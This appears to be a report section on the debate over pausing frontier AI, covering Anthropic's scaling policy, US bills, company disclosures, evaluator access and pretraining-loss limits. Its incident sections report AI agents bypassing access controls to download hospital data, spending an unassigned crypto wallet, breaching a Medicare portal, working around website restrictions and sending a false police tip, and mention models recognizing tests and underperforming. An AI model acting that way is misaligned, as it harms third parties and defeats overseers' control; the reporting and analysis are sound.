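Advocates of an immediate pause also object to where a conditional pause places the burden of proof. If training stops only when a test reveals danger, a company can continue after an unclear result, and everyone else bears the risk. Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden on developers, who would have to state the assumptions behind their evaluations, for instance that testers have considered every serious threat and drawn out the model's full capabilities. Developers who couldn't justify those assumptions would have to stop.

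Unclear results are already a practical problem. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic had accepted part of the burden of proof in 2024, when it began requiring a positive argument that each model was far enough from its thresholds, but its own executives still judged whether the argument was good enough.

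### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) set out the best-known conditional pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The company sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. For each level, it would list the dangerous abilities, the security it needed before training such a model, and the precautions it needed before releasing one. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build a model before it could meet these requirements. A dangerous ability would therefore not have stopped work if the safeguards were ready.

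When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that the fourth safety level might require methods that were still unsolved research problems, such as looking inside a model to show that it was unlikely to do something catastrophic. If researchers hadn't solved those problems in time, the company would have had to pause until they did. For that one company, this came close to the halt that PauseAI wants.

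In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

Anthropic then began to adjust its thresholds. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself, at the threshold it had first chosen, did not require the third level's safeguards. A model that reached that threshold would instead get more tests, and Anthropic would prepare stronger safeguards sooner. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security had to withstand. Either change may have been sensible, since a company that learns more about a risk should correct a badly chosen threshold. But Anthropic was changing the rules that would determine when it had to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as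 a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This had not happened yet, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

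Anthropic kept two narrower commitments to delay. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model above its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. In April it added that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances, and the July version of the policy says the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

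Neither commitment is likely to stop much development. With OpenAI and Google so close behind, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. And if every company adopted the other commitment, each could wait for its rivals to prove themselves safe first. A shared auditor or a law would remove that difficulty by requiring every company to stop at the same time.

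*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. One commenter on the essay replied that Anthropic employees had never told them the commitment depended on other companies, and that Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy. Karnofsky, who had made the case for conditional pauses, helped to end the most prominent commitment to one. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Mowshowitz, he argued for the change and now thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. He was not at Anthropic when it made them.

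Anthropic's concern about rivals is reasonable, and many critics of a pause by the United States alone share it. But rivals were just as much of a problem in 2023, and the company made the promise anyway. Its earlier policy still had some influence on others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

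### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

By November 2026 the threshold that mattered most was the one for AI systems speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, and it has several conditions:

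- Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI.
- The rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple the computing power they use and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

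Anthropic had also changed this threshold. In February, it had defined the threshold as a model's ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If progress without AI's help had sped up since then, the new standard was harder to meet.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed what Anthropic said about the threshold in the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. On 10 November it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from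 current models. Zinner points out that both of these last statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

The announcement did not lead to a pause. Under the July policy, Anthropic planned to respond to the threshold by:

- completing ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
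- logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models
- assessing its models' alignment systematically, partly by looking inside them
- improving its search for ways around its safeguards until its own testers did better than the outsiders it pays to find them
- publishing its progress in reports that at least one independent expert would review.

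It had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met. On 10 November it told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither its own employees nor even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Alignment researchers would have to supply most of the evidence for that last argument. The 2025 policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, at which Anthropic would have had to stop unless the required safeguards were in place.

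Anthropic did avoid one weakness of conditional pauses by acting on a forecast, which makes sense because test results can prove that research has sped up only after it has done so. The evaluator METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though its researchers mostly leaned toward thinking it had not. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the company has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. A company may also find it easier to announce that it has met a threshold when the announcement doesn't oblige it to stop. Limits based on pretraining loss are attractive partly for this reason, since companies can measure the loss as they train.

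### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

PauseAI US does not want a pause to wait for a test result, but it supports a bill built around evaluations, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025.

The bill would apply to anyone who develops an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit in the Sanders bill. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would have to set up a program to test these systems for problems such as loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include the model, its code and its training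 data. A developer that refused could not release its system and would have to pay at least $1 million for each day it was in violation.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model that did terribly on every test, as long as the developer had taken part in the program and given the department what it asked for. The bill wouldn't stop training runs either. The department would use the results to write a plan for Congress, due within 360 days and updated every year, recommending standards, licensing rules and ways of monitoring AI hardware. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including possible nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

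At its Washington conference, PauseAI US told volunteers to ask congressional offices first for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for public statements about the risk of extinction. Support for the bill was the third request, a compromise, but the group thought the bill good enough to endorse despite having little money for lobbying. Endorsing it is consistent with wanting an immediate pause, since the bill doesn't make a pause depend on the tests. Government testers could give Congress evidence that no company had selected, and members who would never sponsor a halt might support gathering it. However, Congress might treat the tests as enough. Alaga and Schuett thought the same worry about their own scheme was overblown because experts agree that no single measure will suffice, but legislators may be easier to satisfy than experts.

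People at the conference disagreed about whether the bill was serious policy or a messaging bill, which sponsors introduce to make a point and don't expect to pass. The MIRI employee who wrote about the event had mixed feelings but mentioned the bill in a meeting. Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), presents the bill as a way to get "real transparency" from developers before they release new systems. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate AI and no new money, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines already amounts to regulation and would certainly lead to more.

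The bill's duties and penalties are specific and would bind the largest developers within months, which supports those who take it seriously. Those who doubt it can point to its lack of progress. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. PauseAI US has asked members of that committee to push for a vote, but the bill, like the Sanders bill, has only until early January to pass.

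If the sponsors try again, they could turn the bill into a conditional pause by forbidding developers to train or release a model that fails a safety evaluation. They would need to define failure, and the bill's current definitions are too broad for that. Under the bill, a system that behaves "contrary to its instruction" counts as a loss of control, which would include a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one.

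## Do company disclosures help the case for a pause or take its place?

Congress has not passed the Risk Evaluation Act, so most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from disclosures that companies make voluntarily or under a few state laws. Campaigners for a pause use these disclosures as evidence, and they protest when a promised one is late. Some opponents of a pause argue that disclosure is a better policy. Both sides can therefore cite the same incident report, whether to argue for stopping AI development or for letting it continue under observation.

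### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In June 2025, PauseAI protested over a missing document, in what was then its biggest protest. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other organizations had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* reproduces. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

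The timeline below draws on PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and an article in TIME.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, without a safety report |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says the report is missing because the release is experimental, and that safety tests have already taken place |
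| 9 April | Google does not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute tested the model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a first model card, with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages and mentions outside testers, but does not name them |
| 30 June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
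| 29 August | UK lawmakers publish an open letter, and Google DeepMind names some of the testers |

The "experimental" label was a poor excuse for the missing safety report, because Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) also described the omission as an apparent violation of promises to the US government.

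PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before release, and of explicitly breaking its promise to explain the role of governments. The second accusation is stronger. Google said it had tested the model before release, and the words "as appropriate" in the first promise let it decide how much outside testing to consider. For the second promise, it's hard to see how saying whether a government institute had tested the model would have revealed a commercial secret.

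In *The Google DeepMind Protest*, PauseAI called a moratorium on frontier AI its "ultimate goal", but the protesters first asked Google for "basic accountability" rather than a stop to training. PauseAI accepted that the models of the time were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued that a company that ignores a safety promise while the risks are low will be even less likely to keep one when the risks are high and competition is fiercer.

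PauseAI's volunteers then asked their representatives to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty lawmakers had signed at publication and 63 had signed later, including a former defence secretary and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside groups that tested each model, with dates.

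Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave the institute the model only after the public release.

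The campaign probably helped get this answer, since Google had not addressed an earlier press request for the same information. The answer was also embarrassing, because it showed that the government's testers had received the model no earlier than the public. But it came five months after the release and did not delay any model.

Other companies had similar gaps. When the letter came out, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had published its report on a tool called Deep Research 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first model card. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said the group had concentrated on Google DeepMind because it was nearby. That is a reasonable way to choose a protest target, but it means the protest is not evidence that Google was the worst offender.

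### The incident reports of 2026

In 2025, companies mostly disclosed test results. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also began publishing a list of cases in which its models took unauthorized actions. The list had reached 19 cases by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of them dated from May or June, and OpenAI typically took months to notice or disclose them.

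In one case OpenAI classed as critical, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The model had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but continued. During a test on 26 June, another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out about the payment in September.

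These reports are more useful than a count of incidents because they include some of the models' reasoning, which shows that a model can raise the right objection to an action and still take it. Alignment researchers can use such cases to look for the cause. In the hospital case, for example, an automated grader had not consistently flagged the behavior, so training might have rewarded it.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the reporting procedure that OpenAI announced in September. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior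 leadership.

A six-day deadline helps little when nobody notices an incident for two months. The deadline also excludes complex incidents, which probably include breaking into another organization's systems, and those are the cases in which outsiders most need a quick warning. The Australian magazine Information Age reported one such delay, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

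Anthropic reported a similar problem on 9 October, saying that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in July one of Anthropic's smaller models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

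Campaigners quickly used this material. *Do not accept*, a campaign website that parodies a company's terms of service, says that "our AIs are already escaping our control". It cites the investigations of the Hugging Face attack and news coverage of the Australian breach as support. It also cites Anthropic's own safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its claim that models are learning to recognize tests and change their behavior.

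In these incidents, as in the Hugging Face attack, companies lost control of particular agents, not of their models in general. Many security experts told Axios that basic security measures could have prevented a lot of these incidents. OpenAI partly agreed. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, blamed both weak security controls and models that had advanced faster than the company expected.

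If weak security was the main cause, companies could fix much of the problem without a pause. Chen said instead that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed", and described disclosure as one way to pace development. His statement supports slowing down more than stopping, but it is a notable admission from a company that had just begun training a much stronger model.

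Counting published incidents is a bad way to compare companies. Suppose one company has 50 incidents and publishes 20, while another has 100 and publishes five. The first company looks four times as bad, although it had half as many incidents and was more honest about them. If campaigners and journalists punish whoever publishes most, companies will learn to publish less. A legal duty to report would weaken that incentive, because a careful company would no longer be volunteering for bad publicity that its rivals avoid.

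### What Anthropic redacted

Outside evaluators can see evidence that a company would never publish, but the company may still control what the evaluators make public. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the clearest example.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

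METR's estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. Its main calculation gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave factors from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Readers can do little to narrow this range, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

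Pause advocates can't easily dismiss that explanation. Many of them worry that safety work spreads ideas for building stronger models, and MIRI's draft treaty would forbid publishing some of the same kinds of research. If Anthropic had released everything, its rivals might have caught up faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was dangerous to publish. A government agency could read all of it under a duty of confidentiality, as officials already do with military and medical secrets.

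METR could at least tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic's public and private reports show how much a redaction can change a reader's impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

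The public statement was literally consistent with that number, but it left out how close the number was to two. In Anthropic's own illustration, developers make a ninefold gain in a normal year. A factor of 1.97 would raise that to about 76-fold, and a factor of two to 81-fold. The difference is trivial for judging whether AI development is getting out of hand, but it can determine whether a company says it has reached a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, even if the company had already crossed its threshold.

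Access on these terms was fairly new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto makes a published review weaker evidence that the company's critics have had their say, because the public never learns about reviews the company has blocked.

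METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a private supplement that included some results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration. The criticism may have led Anthropic to give METR better evidence, but readers of the public report couldn't see most of that evidence.

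People who favor a halt used METR's conclusions despite the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the conclusions as a sign that "We are running out of time" and pointed out that people could stop the labs, or the labs could choose to stop. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) He regretted the redactions. A politician who wanted to vote for a pause because of METR's estimate would have to trust METR's judgment, and an opponent could fairly object that outsiders couldn't check it.

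### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

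The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

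Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company is entitled to protect some information, even from an evaluator it has invited. But OpenAI could have said what kind of rule the researchers allegedly broke without revealing the information. Its silence makes it harder for other employees to know what they can safely tell METR, and the three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

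Outside scrutiny of OpenAI continued after the dismissals. Later that month, METR published a review that found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own agents. Still, people who want a pause have reason to worry about any system in which evaluators need the company's permission and employees who help them can lose their jobs.

### What the laws and the White House accord require

Laws could make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written for frontier AI developers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it and takes effect in January 2027. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google,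 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to take the first steps by the end of the month.

| | What companies have to do | Penalty | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
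| White House accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | None of its own | No |

SB 53 would have helped in the Gemini case because it requires the report no later than the model's release. It exempts a release whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but Google would have had trouble claiming that exemption for a release to hundreds of millions of free users.

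SB 53 is less helpful with incidents like those of 2026. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the download of hospital data. The state also keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only an anonymized summary, so campaigners would learn less from that summary than from OpenAI's voluntary list.

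SB 53 lets companies redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. METR had a similar arrangement at Anthropic. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator, which is where Korbak said his trouble began.

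SB 53 comes close to enforcing a conditional pause by letting California fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A company that promised to stop at a threshold and then carried on would be breaking the law. But a $1 million fine is small for such a company, and the rule gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, although it cited its rivals' behavior as the reason and nothing shows that the law influenced it.

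The accord calls for outside audits, which neither state law requires. But the companies are supposed to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies will also choose their own auditors. An auditor who found something alarming could tell the company, but the accord gives nobody the power to keep a model off the market.

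### Does disclosure lead to stronger rules?

Amodei is the best-known supporter of starting with disclosure and leaving room for tougher rules later. In a June 2025 newspaper article, he proposed a federal law requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test them and what they do about the risks. He thought the information would help Congress decide whether to do more. PauseAI wants a very different result but also expects disclosure to help. It argued that holding Google to its promises would make it easier to pass AI regulation later. Chen hoped that OpenAI's incident reports would inform shared standards and regulations.

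Miller of PauseAI UK is less patient with this approach. Two months after the protest, he told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation." In Britain, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had promised during the 2024 election campaign to require leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to fit better with the Trump administration's approach. Parliament still had only the voluntary pledge that Google had treated loosely.

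Miller complained about pledges, and a legal duty to publish would address part of his complaint. But the American state laws suggest that even compulsory disclosure can take the place of stronger rules. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, which has no such ban. New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the rewritten law omits the ban.

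In both states, a rule that could have kept a model off the market became a disclosure requirement. This doesn't show that disclosure defeated the stronger rule, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 existed. He might have vetoed a second attempt too, which would have left California with no law on frontier AI. Disclosure probably replaces stronger rules mainly when a governor or president who has decided against them wants something else to sign. President Trump, who opposes a pause, signed the accord six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill.

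Disclosure has changed what people ask for. Company safety frameworks began as voluntary documents and became the basis of disclosure laws in California and New York within about two years. After the incidents of July 2026, bills and campaigns went much further, and legislators learned many of the details from the companies and their evaluators. Compulsory disclosure has not yet led to a power to stop a model in the United States.

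Legislators who want both disclosure and a pause could write them into the same law. A stronger version of the Risk Evaluation Act could let the government block a release if the model failed its tests or the company withheld too much information for officials to judge it. Companies would then have a reason to pay for alignment research and outside testing that officials could check, since they couldn't sell a model they were unable to explain.

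## Can a published measure of progress set a speed limit for AI?

Officials with the power to block a model would need a way to tell how capable it was. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models, which AI companies normally keep secret. OpenAI suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until people could understand and monitor AI well enough, an approach it calls pacing. But if the limit were set at the level of the best existing models, companies could not pretrain better ones, which is a large part of what advocates of an immediate pause want.

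### From a slower pace to a delayed model

Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI models across the industry since about that summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him because a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

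Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the backlog of unexplained behavior when they defend a halt. Amodei opposes a halt, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

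His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

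At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely. He also outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This would write a conditional pause into law. Anthropic had dropped its own promise of a conditional pause nine months earlier.

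In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the model's parameters) from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help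 improve future ones.

Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but they slow it only a little. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. To return to the earlier pace, Anthropic would have to stop all its capabilities work, not just pretraining, for six weeks in every twelve. The 14-day wait is milder still, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

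### What OpenAI proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He admitted that publishing these figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

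Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. If L is the loss, calculated with natural logarithms,

perplexity = e^L.

A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 therefore lowers the perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7. A perplexity of 7 means, roughly, that the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as if there were seven equally likely options. One divided by the perplexity is the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean of those probabilities).

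OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Code is more predictable than most prose, so the losses are low. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with more exact ones for the latest models from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in Chinese of both companies' data. The last two columns follow from the loss, assuming natural logarithms.

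| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | 48% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though the improvement from 40% to 47% looks small. Most tokens in a program are easy to guess, so later gains come mainly from the hard ones, which require working out what the program is doing.

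Loss has some advantages as a basis for a limit. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model has not yet learned to act as an agent. Loss also keeps falling after models reach the top score on ordinary tests. A model at this stage has no obvious way to fake a poor result because it is only predicting text, whereas a finished model might recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform.

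Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects the first reactions to OpenAI's post. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped companies could agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR wanted other companies to publish their figures too, and called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on. Yudkowsky was less impressed, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph.

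His remark points to a serious difficulty, because whoever chooses a limit has to guess which abilities will appear below it. People learned that 0.76 was enough for new mathematics only after OpenAI had trained such a model. No one knows how low loss can go, either. No model can predict every token, because programmers make some arbitrary choices. Going from 0.732 to 0.69 would take a model about halfway to the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test if that were 0.65, but only a tenth of the way if it were 0.30.

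### How fast is loss falling?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

If loss kept falling at the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, reaching those levels would take about 17 and 28 months. At the newer rate, a company that wanted a limit in place before the next set of abilities would have until early 2027 to agree on one, which is very little time to define a milestone and find someone to judge it.

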